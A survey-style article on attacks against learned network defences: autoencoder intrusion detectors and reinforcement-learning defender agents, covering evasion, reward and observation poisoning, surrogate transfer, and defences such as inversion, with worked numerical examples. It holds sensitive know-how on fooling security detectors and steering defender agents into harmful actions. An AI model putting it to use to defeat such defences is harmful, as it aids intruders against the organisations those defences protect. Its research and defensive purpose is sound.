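# Attacks on deep reinforcement learning and unsupervised models used for security, and the defences still missing

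## Learned defenders and how they can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers mislead systems that learn from data and how designers can prevent it. Most of its results concern classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes such as malicious and benign. Computer security also uses models that learn in other ways. Some learn what normal behaviour looks like from unlabelled records of a network or program, and raise an alarm when something departs from it. Others learn by trial and error how to respond to an intruder, which is called deep reinforcement learning when a neural network does the learning.

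An imagined company has three hundred laptops, a file server and a database of customer records. Sensors turn every network connection into a row of numbers that includes its duration, the bytes and packets sent in each direction, and the ports at either end. An autoencoder, a neural network trained only on the company's ordinary traffic, processes each row and raises an alarm when the row looks unusual. The alarms go to a defender agent, a program that runs a learned response policy. Every minute, the agent either leaves each host (any computer on the network) alone, isolates it from the others, or restores it from a clean copy of its disk. Each response has a drawback. For example, isolating a laptop stops the intruder but also interrupts the employee using it.

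An intruder who has taken over one laptop and wants to reach the database can shape the traffic so that the detector raises no alarm, or accept the alarms and exploit the agent's response. The agent may also depend on the detector's alerts. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) gave their simulated agent alerts instead of raw logs, because existing tools already turn logs into alerts. On a network of ten subnets, over 100 million training steps, an agent with a perfect detector did at least as well as one with the simulator's original view. Real detectors make mistakes, and an attacker who deceives one also controls part of what the agent sees.

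### Alarms from models without labels

An autoencoder has two halves. As Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence*, describe it, an encoder turns the input into a hidden representation and a decoder rebuilds the input from that. For anomaly detection the hidden representation is usually much smaller than the input, so the network rebuilds well only what follows the regularities of its training data. Write x for the row of numbers and x̂ for the rebuilt copy. The reconstruction error is the distance between them, commonly the sum of squared differences:

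e(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The detector raises an alarm when e(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The model is trained without labels showing which connections are attacks. The operator picks τ, typically from the errors on benign traffic kept out of training. With τ at the 99th percentile of those errors, a company with a million benign connections a day gets about ten thousand false alarms a day. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets an intruder's traffic produce larger errors without raising an alarm.

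Reconstruction error can also help protect other models. Oseni and colleagues describe MagNet, a defence that rejects inputs its autoencoder reconstructs badly before they reach a classifier. Accuracy reached 99% on adversarial inputs from most of the attacks its designers considered. Both uses rely on an autoencoder reconstructing hostile inputs badly, so an attacker will try to craft inputs that it reconstructs well.

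A pretrained encoder turns traffic, logs or code into vectors, lists of numbers that other models take as input, but has no threshold and raises no alarms itself. Its builders train it on unlabelled records, often by hiding part of each record and having the network predict the missing part. Detectors that share an encoder also share its weaknesses. *Adversarial Learning in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2020) reports a case from biometrics in which attackers who worked on a known "teacher" network also affected recognition models that reused its layers, without knowing how those models were built. The case is a warning for intrusion detection only by analogy, because it concerns face and iris recognition, and teachers of that kind typically learn from labelled pictures.

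### Responses from a learned policy

The standard mathematical description of the defender agent's task is the Markov decision process. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, define it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R and the transition probabilities P. On the company network, a state records which hosts the intruder holds and which services are running. The actions are the ones listed above. The agent receives a numerical reward after each step, such as minus one for every service that employees cannot reach. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters once the current state is known. The agent does not know P at the start and has to learn from experience.

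A policy, written π, maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking it in a given state and following the policy from then on. Nguyen and Reddi (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security*, give it as

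Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E[rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + … | sₜ, aₜ]

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the intruder has reached the file server. Restoring the server loses one point of work now and nothing later, so the Q-value of restoring is −1. Waiting loses nothing now, but the intruder then does two points of damage in each of the next two steps before the episode ends, so the Q-value of waiting is 0 − 1.8 − 1.62 = −3.42. Restoring is the better action, even though waiting has the higher immediate reward.

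Algorithms differ in what the neural network computes. A deep Q-network estimates Q-values. It stores experiences (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory, draws them at random, and moves its estimate for each towards the reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. Policy-gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjust the action probabilities directly. Actor-critic methods train one network to act and another to estimate how good the outcome will be.

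No defender sees the true state of the network. The agent receives an observation that may be incomplete or wrong, so researchers call the process partially observable. Many defender agents train in a simulator called CybORG. In the version that Oesch and colleagues examined, the observation has two fields per host, one for the attacker's last activity there (none, scan or exploit) and one for how far the host is compromised. By default, the agent sees every move the attacker makes. Oesch and colleagues replaced this with detection probabilities they thought realistic, such as 50% for a new user account, 15% for a new process and 5% for a new session. The agent's performance depended on these probabilities, and they warn that an agent trained with the wrong ones may fail on a real network.

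### The attack on a classifier, for comparison

Research on adversarial inputs grew up around classifiers, and the simplest attack there is the fast gradient sign method. It needs a malicious input x, its correct label y, and the model's loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, that is, how fast the loss rises as each number in the row increases, and takes a single step:

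x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ Loss(x, y))

The sign function keeps only whether each gradient is positive or negative, so every number in the row with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's weights, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the input.

A small ε can be enough because small changes to many features add up, as a linear model shows. Suppose a detector computes a weighted sum of 100 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and reports an attack when the sum is above zero. Moving every feature by 0.05 in the right direction shifts the sum by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Stronger versions of the attack repeat this step, clipping the result each time to keep it close to the original input. Projected gradient descent, a common test of robustness, works this way.

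The formula requires a label, y, which neither of the company's two models has. The autoencoder was trained without labels, and the agent has no list of correct actions because whether it was right to restore a server at noon depends on what happens afterwards. An attacker therefore has to replace the classification loss with another quantity, which can be the reconstruction error for an autoencoder or the agent's own Q-values for a policy.

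### What an attacker can reach and know

Changing an input at the time of use so that a trained model misjudges it is evasion. Poisoning changes what a model learns from. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present, and poisoning is one way to plant it. Which of these an attacker can attempt depends on access. Behzadan and Munir list the exposed parts of a reinforcement-learning agent as its environment, its sensors, its reward signal, its stored experience and the actuators that carry out its actions. For training data Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish attackers who have no access from those who can read it, add to it or modify it. On the company network the main possibilities look like this:

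| What the attacker reaches | Example | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Forging or suppressing alerts on their way to the agent | Evasion; poisoning if the agent is still learning |
| Rewards | Falsifying the uptime readings behind the reward | Poisoning |
| Training data | Sending traffic that the autoencoder later learns from, or editing the agent's replay memory | Poisoning, backdoors |
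| Model weights | Copying or replacing the file that holds the network | Precise evasion from a copy; a backdoor from a replacement |
| Only the network | Choosing which host to attack, when and how | Evasion through ordinary moves |

The attack in the bottom row requires the least access, since the intruder is already on the network. To write to the agent's memory or weights, an attacker also needs a second break-in, an insider, or a tampered download. An experiment that grants such access measures what happens after the attacker has obtained it.

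An attacker's knowledge of the model varies separately from their access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and, for gradient methods, its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Rosenberg and colleagues add a gray-box attack, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features the model uses. They consider white-box knowledge rare in practice, although an insider might have it and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a model from its outputs. Querying is also risky, because each query to the company's autoencoder is a real connection that may set off an alarm.

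An attacker without access to the target model can train a surrogate on similar data, run a white-box attack on it and send the resulting input to the target. This works because adversarial inputs often transfer from one model to another. Behzadan and Munir describe an early experiment in which they trained a second deep Q-network in the same environment as their target, and more than 70% of the perturbations made for one also worked on the other. The reasons for transfer are still poorly understood, and Oseni and colleagues cite experiments in which it fails.

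An attacker may also know the defence, including any detector added to catch adversarial inputs, and plan around it. Rosenberg and colleagues call this a transparent-box attack, though such an attacker is more often called adaptive. Testing defences against adaptive attackers is important. Oseni and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner, who showed how to bypass ten published methods for detecting adversarial inputs by changing the quantity that the attack optimises.

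Some attackers want to disrupt a system rather than evade detection. Rosenberg and colleagues describe attacks on availability, in which the attacker gives malicious sessions many features of regular traffic until the system starts to block legitimate users. A defender agent that can isolate hosts gives attackers another way to cause disruption. If forged alerts cause the agent to cut off a company's database, the company loses access to it without any further work by the attacker.

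### From a row of numbers back to real packets

The fast gradient sign method works in feature space, which consists of the numbers a model takes as input. An intruder has to work in problem space, which consists of the packets, programs or logs from which software computes those numbers. A point in feature space may not correspond to anything in problem space. Suppose three of the autoencoder's features are the number of packets in a connection, the total bytes and the mean packet size. The mean is the total bytes divided by the number of packets, so a gradient step that raises the mean, lowers the total and leaves the number of packets unchanged describes a connection that cannot exist.

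Protocols and the attack's own purpose impose other limits, because a packet needs a valid structure and an exploit has to arrive intact. Many fields are also categorical, with no small steps between values. Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether replacing a program's call to write a file with a call to read one would count as a small change, and it would in any case alter what the program does. The same problem affects the agent's observation in CybORG. A field that can hold only "none", "scan" or "exploit" has no value slightly above "scan", so adding a small fraction to it produces a value that matches no event on the network.

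Rosenberg and colleagues separate feature-vector attacks, which output only altered numbers, from end-to-end attacks, which output a working sample. In network intrusion detection and in industrial and other cyber-physical systems, fewer than 10% of the attacks they reviewed were end-to-end. Most of the attacks on traffic anomaly detectors altered summary statistics without showing how to produce packets with those statistics. A high success rate in feature space shows that the model misclassifies certain feature values, but an intruder may be unable to create a working sample that has them.

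A common measure of a defence's robustness is the smallest perturbation that changes a decision. A certified radius is a proven version of this measure. Input changes up to that size cannot change a decision or, for a policy, reduce the return below a stated bound. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that the smallest perturbation is the right measure in security. An attacker can append any amount of text to a program file without a user noticing, while altering one byte elsewhere may stop the program from running. They know of no numerical measure of how hard a feature is to change.

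### What is in use

Learned detection is in use, but the evidence for this is general. Nguyen and Reddi describe both supervised and unsupervised methods as widely used for intrusion detection, and Oesch and colleagues refer to current security products that run deep neural networks and keep training them on new data. Neither source gives the number of products or how many of the detectors are autoencoders.

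The published record suggests that learned response, by contrast, is not yet in use. Oesch and colleagues wrote in 2024 that autonomous cyber agents "are still not used in practice." Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), who audited a benchmark built on CybORG in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, knew of no production defender whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. They write that companies automate response with playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reimage a machine when a known signature appears. This doesn't prove that no learned policy is deployed, since a vendor could run one without disclosing it, but two groups who work on such agents agree.

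Much of the delay comes from training. An agent needs thousands to millions of practice rounds, each from a known starting point, and nobody can reset a working company network that often or supply live intrusions for the agent to learn from. So researchers use simulators and small testbeds. Rice and colleagues note that the evidence for learned defenders comes almost entirely from these settings. Nearly all the evidence on attacking learned defenders also comes from simulators and testbeds. Oesch and colleagues describe a US defence research programme called CASTLE, which requires its contractors to show that their agents work on part of an actual network.

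### How surveys came to name a gap

Behzadan and Munir called research on the security of deep reinforcement learning "sparse and sporadic" in 2018, about a year after the first reports that small perturbations could mislead deep reinforcement learning policies. Oseni and colleagues later reviewed 16 surveys of AI security from 2018 to 2020. One omitted threats to reinforcement learning, others covered only classification, and one included attacks on reinforcement learning but covered a small fraction of the literature. They listed the lack of research on attacks beyond classification as an open problem, with reinforcement learning as the example. Nguyen and Reddi surveyed reinforcement learning for security and found very few studies of it under adversarial conditions.

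Rosenberg and colleagues wrote the survey closest to security practice, but they do not belong in this list because they name neither deep reinforcement learning nor unsupervised models as a gap. They propose future work on backdoors, attacks that exhaust computing resources, model theft, flaws in machine-learning software, end-to-end attacks on complex formats, and better defences. They frame their taxonomy around classifiers, although their tables include an attack on a delivery robot with a learned policy and one on an autoencoder that monitors a water treatment plant.

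The surveys give less support to the idea that researchers have neglected the security of unsupervised models. Behzadan and Munir wrote that the security of both supervised and unsupervised models had already received extensive attention. Oseni and colleagues, however, presented their analysis of attacks on unsupervised learning as something an earlier survey of classification lacked. A systematic review of the robustness of unsupervised models followed in 2023.

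## Poisoning a network-defence agent while it learns

A group from the University of Melbourne and the Australian defence department's research arm published experiments on poisoning a network-defence agent in 2018 and 2019, at about the same time as the surveys that found the subject neglected. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) expected a defender agent to keep training on the network it protects. The damage from poisoning that training could outlast the false data.

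The experiments use software-defined networks, in which a central program called the controller configures all the switches. An agent connected to the controller can read the state of the whole network and cut off a machine with one command. The networks run in Mininet, an emulator that runs virtual hosts and switches.

### False rewards and false readings on 32 nodes

The 2018 network has 32 nodes and 48 links. An intruder starts on three nodes and spreads towards a critical server. The agent observes 80 bits, one for each node (1 if compromised) and one for each link (1 if switched on). At each step it can isolate and patch a node, reconnect a node, move the critical server, or do nothing, which makes 68 possible actions.

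Han and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, a double deep Q-network (DDQN) and an asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). DDQN picks the best next action with one network and estimates its value with another, because a single network doing both tends to overestimate the value. A3C runs several actor-critic learners in parallel, all updating one shared network. They counted a node as preserved if it was uncompromised and could still reach the critical server. Without poisoning, the DDQN agent preserved 21 nodes and the A3C agent preserved 20.

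Their first attack flipped the sign of rewards, in at most 5% of the agent's experiences. DDQN training lowers the squared error

L = (r + γ Q(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a))²

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state and a\* is the best action there. In each batch of experiences, the attacker looks for the reward to which L is most sensitive and flips its sign, skipping any reward where the gradient indicates that a flip would lower L. Suppose the agent values an action at 0.7, the true reward is 0.5 and the episode then ends. The error is −0.2 and L is 0.04. After the flip the reward is −0.5, the error is −1.2 and L is 1.44.

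The attack raised the loss, but the agent still learned the optimal actions, sometimes after a long delay. One likely reason is that the attacker left 95% of the rewards unchanged. If the attacker had spread the flips evenly over all experiences, the average reward for every action would have shrunk from r to 0.95r − 0.05r = 0.9r, and the ranking of the actions would not have changed. The flips were not spread evenly, so this can only be part of the explanation.

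The second attack falsified states. For each experience, the attacker reported one clean node as compromised (a false positive) and one compromised node as clean (a false negative), choosing the pair that would most steer the agent away from its best next action. An attacker with full access to the model and a free choice of nodes cut the average number of preserved nodes from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C. Limiting the attacker to two possible false positives and two possible false negatives weakened the attack, but the agents still preserved fewer than half as many nodes as they did without it. Attackers who used a surrogate model did almost as well as those with full access, even when the surrogate used the other algorithm. Poisoning only the first three steps of each episode also worked, though less well. The researchers repeated each set of experiments 15 to 25 times.

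As a defence, Han and colleagues tried a form of adversarial training. This normally means training a model on examples of the attack, but here the defender raises any positive reward by 5%, up to a maximum of 1, when the agent chose its action deliberately instead of exploring at random. Early in a poisoning attack, the agent's preferred action is probably still the right one, and the bonus encourages the agent to keep choosing it. They tested this on the DDQN agent against the attacker with restricted nodes and found training "much less vulnerable". They called the results preliminary and showed them only in a chart. A year later they reported that the method did not work well on a larger network.

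### A larger network, partly hidden from the attacker

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) moved to a network of 100 nodes and 172 links and dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the whole topology. The attacker observes 34 nodes and 46 links in one set-up and 51 nodes and 80 links in the other, and can spread only along links it knows. The defender still observes every node and link, through a detection system that catches 90% of compromises.

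The agent has the same four kinds of action as in 2018. If the intruder takes the critical server, or if the agent attempts something invalid such as isolating a node twice, the reward is −1. Otherwise the reward at step t is

rₜ = 1 − α · (Uₜ / |N|) · βᵗ − Cₜ · r_c · βᵗ − mₜ · r_m

Uₜ is the number of nodes that cannot reach the critical server, |N| is the number of nodes in the network, and Cₜ is the number of newly compromised nodes, each of which carries a penalty of r_c. The last term is a penalty of r_m if the agent moves the server (mₜ = 1) and zero if it does not (mₜ = 0). The constants α and β are at least 1. When β is greater than 1, the same losses are penalised more heavily at later steps, which encourages the agent to contain the intruder quickly.

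Suppose α = 1, β = 1.1 and r_c = 0.05, which are invented values. If eight nodes are cut off at step 4 and the intruder has just taken one more, the reward is 1 − 0.117 − 0.073 = 0.81, since 1.1⁴ is about 1.46. The same losses at step 1 would give a reward of 0.86.

The researchers trained many DDQN and A3C agents with different numbers and sizes of layers to find the best policy without poisoning. Against the attacker who observes 34 nodes, this policy isolates four nodes in a fixed order and preserves 92 of the 100 nodes. Against the attacker who observes 51, it isolates five and preserves 82. These results are the baseline for the poisoning experiments.

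### How the attacker chooses what to falsify

The 2019 attack is black-box, so the attacker first trains a surrogate, a DDQN agent that learns to defend the visible part of the network. Han and colleagues used this surrogate to attack both DDQN and A3C defenders.

The attacker then alters the defender's experiences as they arrive. For an experience (s, a, s′, r), it uses the surrogate to find a′, the best action in the next state s′. Each node's state is a single bit, so the attacker can't take small gradient steps. Instead, it flips one node's bit in s′, records the new value of a′, restores the bit and repeats this for every node it can falsify. It then keeps the changes that lowered the value most, up to two false positives and two false negatives per step. The version for A3C defenders lowers the probability of a′ instead of its value.

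Take a network of three nodes, A, B and C, in which the intruder holds only A. The honest report is (1, 0, 0) and the best action is to isolate A, with a Q-value of 0.8. The attacker may add one false positive and one false negative. All the values here are invented:

| Reading the attacker flips | Resulting report (A, B, C) | Q-value of isolating A |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 |
| A reported clean | (0, 0, 0) | 0.1 |
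| B reported compromised | (1, 1, 0) | 0.6 |
| C reported compromised | (1, 0, 1) | 0.4 |

Only A can become a false negative. Of the two possible false positives, flipping C lowers the value further, so the attacker flips A and C and the defender receives (0, 0, 1). Suppose that, with these readings, isolating C has a value of 0.7 and isolating A only 0.05. The agent isolates C, a healthy node, while the intruder continues to spread from A, and then learns from the results of this wrong action. Its estimate for the previous action also becomes wrong, because that estimate includes the value of the state that followed.

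The attacker could not falsify every node it observed. Han and colleagues first ran the attack without limits, counted how often it selected each node, and then allowed only the most frequent choices, with four, six or eight possible false positives and two possible false negatives. The lists of allowed nodes differed between DDQN and A3C defenders although the surrogate was the same. This suggests that the lists came from trial runs against each kind of defender, which a real attacker might not be able to carry out.

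### Searching for the opposite change

The 2019 paper proposes a defence called inversion, which tries to undo the false readings before the agent learns from them. Because the attacker searched for the flips that most lowered the value of an action, the defender searches for the flips that most raise it. The defender does not know which nodes the attacker can falsify, so it has to try all of them, and it has to guess how many readings are false. The agent can then train on the corrected experience alone or on both the corrected and uncorrected versions.

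In the three-node example, the defender receives (0, 0, 1), and the best action for that report is to isolate C. Suppose the defender expects one false positive and one false negative. C is the only node reported as compromised, so the defender marks it clean. It then has to mark either A or B as compromised. If the value of isolating C is 0.65 with A marked and 0.5 with B marked, the defender picks A and recovers the true report, (1, 0, 0). If the two values were swapped, it would pick B and train on (0, 1, 0), which is wrong about both A and B.

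The recovery is therefore not guaranteed. Han and colleagues reason that a defender who knew the attacker's limits could exactly reverse the attacker's change by raising the value of a′, the action the attacker suppressed. In their published algorithm, however, the defender takes a′ to be the best action for the report it received, which the attacker has already altered. The algorithm also appears to flip its best candidates even when the attacker has altered no readings, which would add errors to clean data. Experiments would be needed to show whether this matters.

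### What the attack and the defence achieved

Without a defence, a large share of the poisoned DDQN and A3C agents either lost the critical server or preserved fewer nodes than the baseline. Attacks developed on a DDQN surrogate therefore transfer to A3C agents. Han and colleagues conclude that keeping the defender's model secret is not an effective protection.

The attacker who observed 51 nodes generally did more damage than the one who observed 34. According to the researchers, this is because a surrogate trained on more of the network resembles the defender's model more closely. But this attacker also knew more links to spread along, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

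More false readings per step did not always do more damage. When the attacker had six possible false positives, one false reading of each kind per step hurt the defender more than two of each, probably because using fewer per step let the attacker poison more of the training steps. The choice of nodes mattered a great deal. The defender's detector already missed 10% of compromises by accident, and Han and colleagues saw no obvious effect on the results as long as it caught at least 75%. But a few deliberately chosen false readings could make the agents lose the critical server.

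The researchers tested the defence against their strongest attack, which had 51 visible nodes, eight possible false positives and two possible false negatives, with up to two of each per step. Almost all the undefended agents lost the critical server. With inversion, fewer than 30% did on average, across tests in which the defender assumed one, two or three false readings of each kind. Inversion adds errors to clean data, but these did little harm on this network. When the defender assumed an attack and there was none, most agents still learned the optimal actions, and the affected DDQN agents preserved one node fewer.

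These results are encouraging for a defence that needs so little knowledge of the attacker. However, inversion slows training significantly because the defender searches all 100 nodes for every experience, whereas the attacker searches a list of about ten. The defence results are also averages over an unstated number of runs, and the researchers did not test an attacker who knows about inversion and picks false readings that the search would fail to reverse.

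### Whether an intruder could do this

The network and the intruder are much simpler than real ones. The intruder follows fixed rules and has to compromise every node on the path to the server. Each node is either compromised or clean, while real monitoring tools produce event counts, scores and incomplete logs. Binary states help the defence as well as the attack, because a false bit, unlike a false count, has only one possible correction. Han and colleagues planned to replace the binary states with continuous ones, hide part of the network from the defender, and let the intruder discover more of the network while spreading.

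A more serious objection is to the assumption that the attacker can write directly to the agent's training data. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), researchers at the National Security Agency and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, raise it against both of Han's papers in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*. They argue that such an attacker would have to tamper with network traffic and logs, which encryption and similar measures can protect, and that an attacker this powerful would be unlikely to start by deceiving the agent. Later work on backdoors, including *Fox in the Henhouse* and a doctoral thesis by Vyas (2025), also treats such privileged access as unrealistic. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes influence over the data stream as the more realistic threat, but only in comparison with an attacker who edits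 the model's parameters.

The objection is stronger for false positives than for false negatives. Encryption protects a log on its way to the agent, but an intruder who controls a host can make it produce a false log. In Molina-Markham and colleagues' simulator, an intruder can replace any program on a compromised host. Hiding a compromised node (a false negative) is therefore plausible wherever detection relies on software running on that node. To make a clean node look compromised (a false positive), the intruder has to forge or provoke an alarm on a machine it does not control. In the 2018 experiments, limiting the choice of false negatives weakened the attack more than limiting the choice of false positives, so false negatives may be more damaging as well as more plausible. Neither of Han's papers tests false negatives alone.

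Molina-Markham and colleagues consider indirect influence on observations more realistic, with an intruder using ordinary-looking activity on hosts it already controls. They tested this on a simulated network of ten nodes. The defending agent received counts of events such as file transfers, web requests and failed logins, and could isolate a host or move it to a decoy network. Against an ordinary intruder, an agent trained with a parallel version of the deep Q-network reached an average reward close to the maximum of 1, usually by letting the intruder steal fake data from the decoy. When the intruder added actions that resembled those of normal users, the same algorithm failed to learn a suitable policy, and the intruder stole the real data most of the time.

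This attack needs no access to the agent's data, but the evidence for it is limited to one configuration, and the researchers test no defence. The deceptive intruder was present throughout training, so the agent may have failed because its task was harder, not because the intruder had corrupted what it learned. The researchers also outline a more precise attack, in which the intruder works out which observation would bias the agent most and then infers which actions would produce it, but they leave most of that to future work. In a companion paper, *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021), Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley warn against using reinforcement learning for network defence without strong protection against attacks on the agent.

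### Later experiments

Borchjes, Nyirenda and Leenen (2023), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security in Software Defined Networks*, reused the state attack on a network of 32 hosts. This time the intruder was a learning agent too, and it had full access to the defender's model and experiences. The researchers compared a DDQN defender with one called N2D, which at first acts on a memory of past successes and later hands over to a deep Q-network. They played ten games at each of three lengths, with and without poisoning:

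| Maximum turns per game | DDQN defender's wins, before → after poisoning | N2D defender's wins, before → after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7 → 7 | 7 → 8 |
| 50,000 | 3 → 1 | 6 → 6 |
| 500,000 | 5 → 1 | 3 → 3 |

Borchjes and colleagues conclude that DDQN is more vulnerable than N2D, but ten games are too few to be confident of that. Even if poisoning had no effect, a gap as large as the one between five wins and one would appear in about one comparison in seven. The two defenders were also tested in separate experiments, yet the turn counts for their ten shortest poisoned games are identical, which suggests a mistake in at least one set of results. N2D was affected too. In the longest games it won, it took an average of 15,593 turns to remove the intruder, up from 9,534.

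A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that poisons a network-defence agent's rewards or observations without planting a trigger. The nearest recent examples concern wireless networks. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), the attacker waits until the agent's estimated Q-value passes a threshold, then reverses the reward or scales it down, so that the agent learns to treat good actions as harmful. In *When Critics Disagree* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026), the attacker decides when to give false rewards based on the disagreement between the two neural networks that estimate the agent's returns.

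These attacks are a reason not to read too much into the weak 2018 result for reward tampering. Han and colleagues tested one rule, which flipped at most 5% of rewards and chose them to raise the training loss. The wireless attackers choose when to attack based on how well the agent is doing or how uncertain its estimates are. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites many other ways to poison rewards, attacks on actions and on the environment's transitions, and theoretical work on what an attacker can achieve by changing rewards alone. Nobody appears to have tried the newer reward attacks on an agent that defends a network.

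## Misleading a trained policy through its observations

Han and colleagues falsified the experience from which a defender agent learned. An attacker who arrives after training cannot change the policy that way, but can still change the observations it receives. Suppose the intruder on the imagined company's file server suppresses the alert that would reveal the break-in. The agent then observes a clean server and waits, although the server is still compromised. In the earlier example, restoring the server had a Q-value of −1 and waiting had a Q-value of −3.42, so the false observation lowers the company's return by 2.42 points without changing the agent's weights.

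### The attacker's objective

The attacker looks for a sequence of changes, one per step, that minimises the agent's return. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, write the objective in essentially this form:

minimise over δ₀, …, δ_T₋₁: E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], where aₜ is the action that π ranks highest given sₜ + δₜ

Here sₜ is the true state at step t and δₜ is the change the attacker adds to the observation. The reward and the next state both depend on the true state and the chosen action. A false reading at step 3 can therefore leave the network in a worse state at step 4, even if the attacker does nothing more.

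The problem is trivial unless the attacker's changes to the observations are limited. Some researchers limit the change to each number to ε at every step. Wang and colleagues instead limit the combined length of all the changes in an episode, √(Σₜ‖δₜ‖²) ≤ τ, so the attacker can make one large change at a single step or spread smaller changes over many.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formally models this situation as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. This adds to the ordinary process a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. The attacker is a function ν that picks one of these observations. The agent acts on ν(s), while the environment transitions from the true state s. The usual models of partial observability do not cover this case because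 they give each wrong observation a fixed probability, whereas an attacker picks the one that is worst for the policy in use.

For a fixed policy, the return under the strongest attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

For each observation o that the attacker could show the agent, the sums give the expected return from the actions the agent would then take in the true state s. The attacker picks the observation with the lowest expected return. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeating this calculation converges to the correct values.

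Finding a good policy for the defender is harder. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the best ordinary policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in the other two. An attacker who reports state 1 as state 2, and the other two as state 1, makes this policy choose wrongly every time, so it earns nothing. A policy that acts at random still earns some reward, because false observations can't influence it. Zhang and colleagues also proved that sometimes no policy is best in every state, since protecting one state can mean giving up value in another.

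False observations can lower a policy's value by at most α times the largest shift in action probabilities that any one of them can cause. Here α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max, where R_max is the largest possible absolute reward. For γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 R_max, while a state's value lies between −100 R_max and +100 R_max. The bound therefore gives no information once a false observation can shift the probabilities by more than about one percentage point. It is more useful as a guide to training, because it is lower for policies that act similarly on every observation in B(s).

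### From every frame to the frames that matter

The first experiments, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), applied the fast gradient sign method to policies for four Atari games. The method needs a label for each input. There was none, so the experiments used the policy's own preferred action, on the assumption that a trained policy usually chooses well. A deep Q-network always picks the action with the highest value, which makes the gradient zero for almost every input. To attack it, the experiments converted its Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives higher values higher probabilities.

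In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. The brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so rounding would erase such a change unless the attacker wrote directly to the network's input. Huang and colleagues found that changing a few pixels by large amounts did the most damage. In Pong, a table-tennis game, this attack drew a false ball below the real one, which is more like forging an alert than adding faint noise to a whole image. Perturbations made for one policy also harmed others, including policies trained with a different algorithm, although the effect was weaker.

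This attack altered every frame. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argued that most of those changes are wasted. While the ball is far from the paddle, a wrong move costs nothing, and every altered frame is another chance for someone to notice. An episode of L steps offers 2^L ways to choose which steps to attack, too many to search, so they used a simple rule. The attacker computes

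c(s) = (probability of the agent's most preferred action) − (probability of its least preferred action)

and attacks only when c(s) reaches a threshold β. The attacker then changes the observation so that the agent prefers the action it had ranked last. For a deep Q-network, the probabilities again come from a softmax.

On the file server, the Q-values of −1 and −3.42 become probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08, so c is 0.84. Suppose the Q-values for an idle laptop are 0 for leaving it alone and −0.1 for isolating it. Then c is only 0.05. With β at 0.5, the attacker would falsify the server's reading and report the laptop's truthfully. The rule depends on the agent's own estimates, so it would be unreliable if the agent were badly trained.

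In five Atari games, this attack reduced the reward as much as attacking every step, but attacked only a quarter of the steps. Lin and colleagues also built an attack that lures the agent to a state the attacker has chosen. A planner uses a model that predicts future frames to find a sequence of actions leading to that state. The attacker then perturbs each observation so that the agent takes the next action in the plan. They report that this attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. An intruder might use a similar method to steer a defender agent into isolating the company's own database, but would need a model that predicts how the network responds.

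### Intrusion detectors trained by reinforcement learning

*Evading Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection with Adversarial Attacks* (Merzouk, Delas and colleagues, 2022) tested an intrusion detector trained by reinforcement learning against two gradient attacks, the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, which repeats the gradient step in smaller sizes. Both attacks made detection significantly worse, and the iterative one did more damage, according to the summary in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues are a different group from the one that defined the state-adversarial process.

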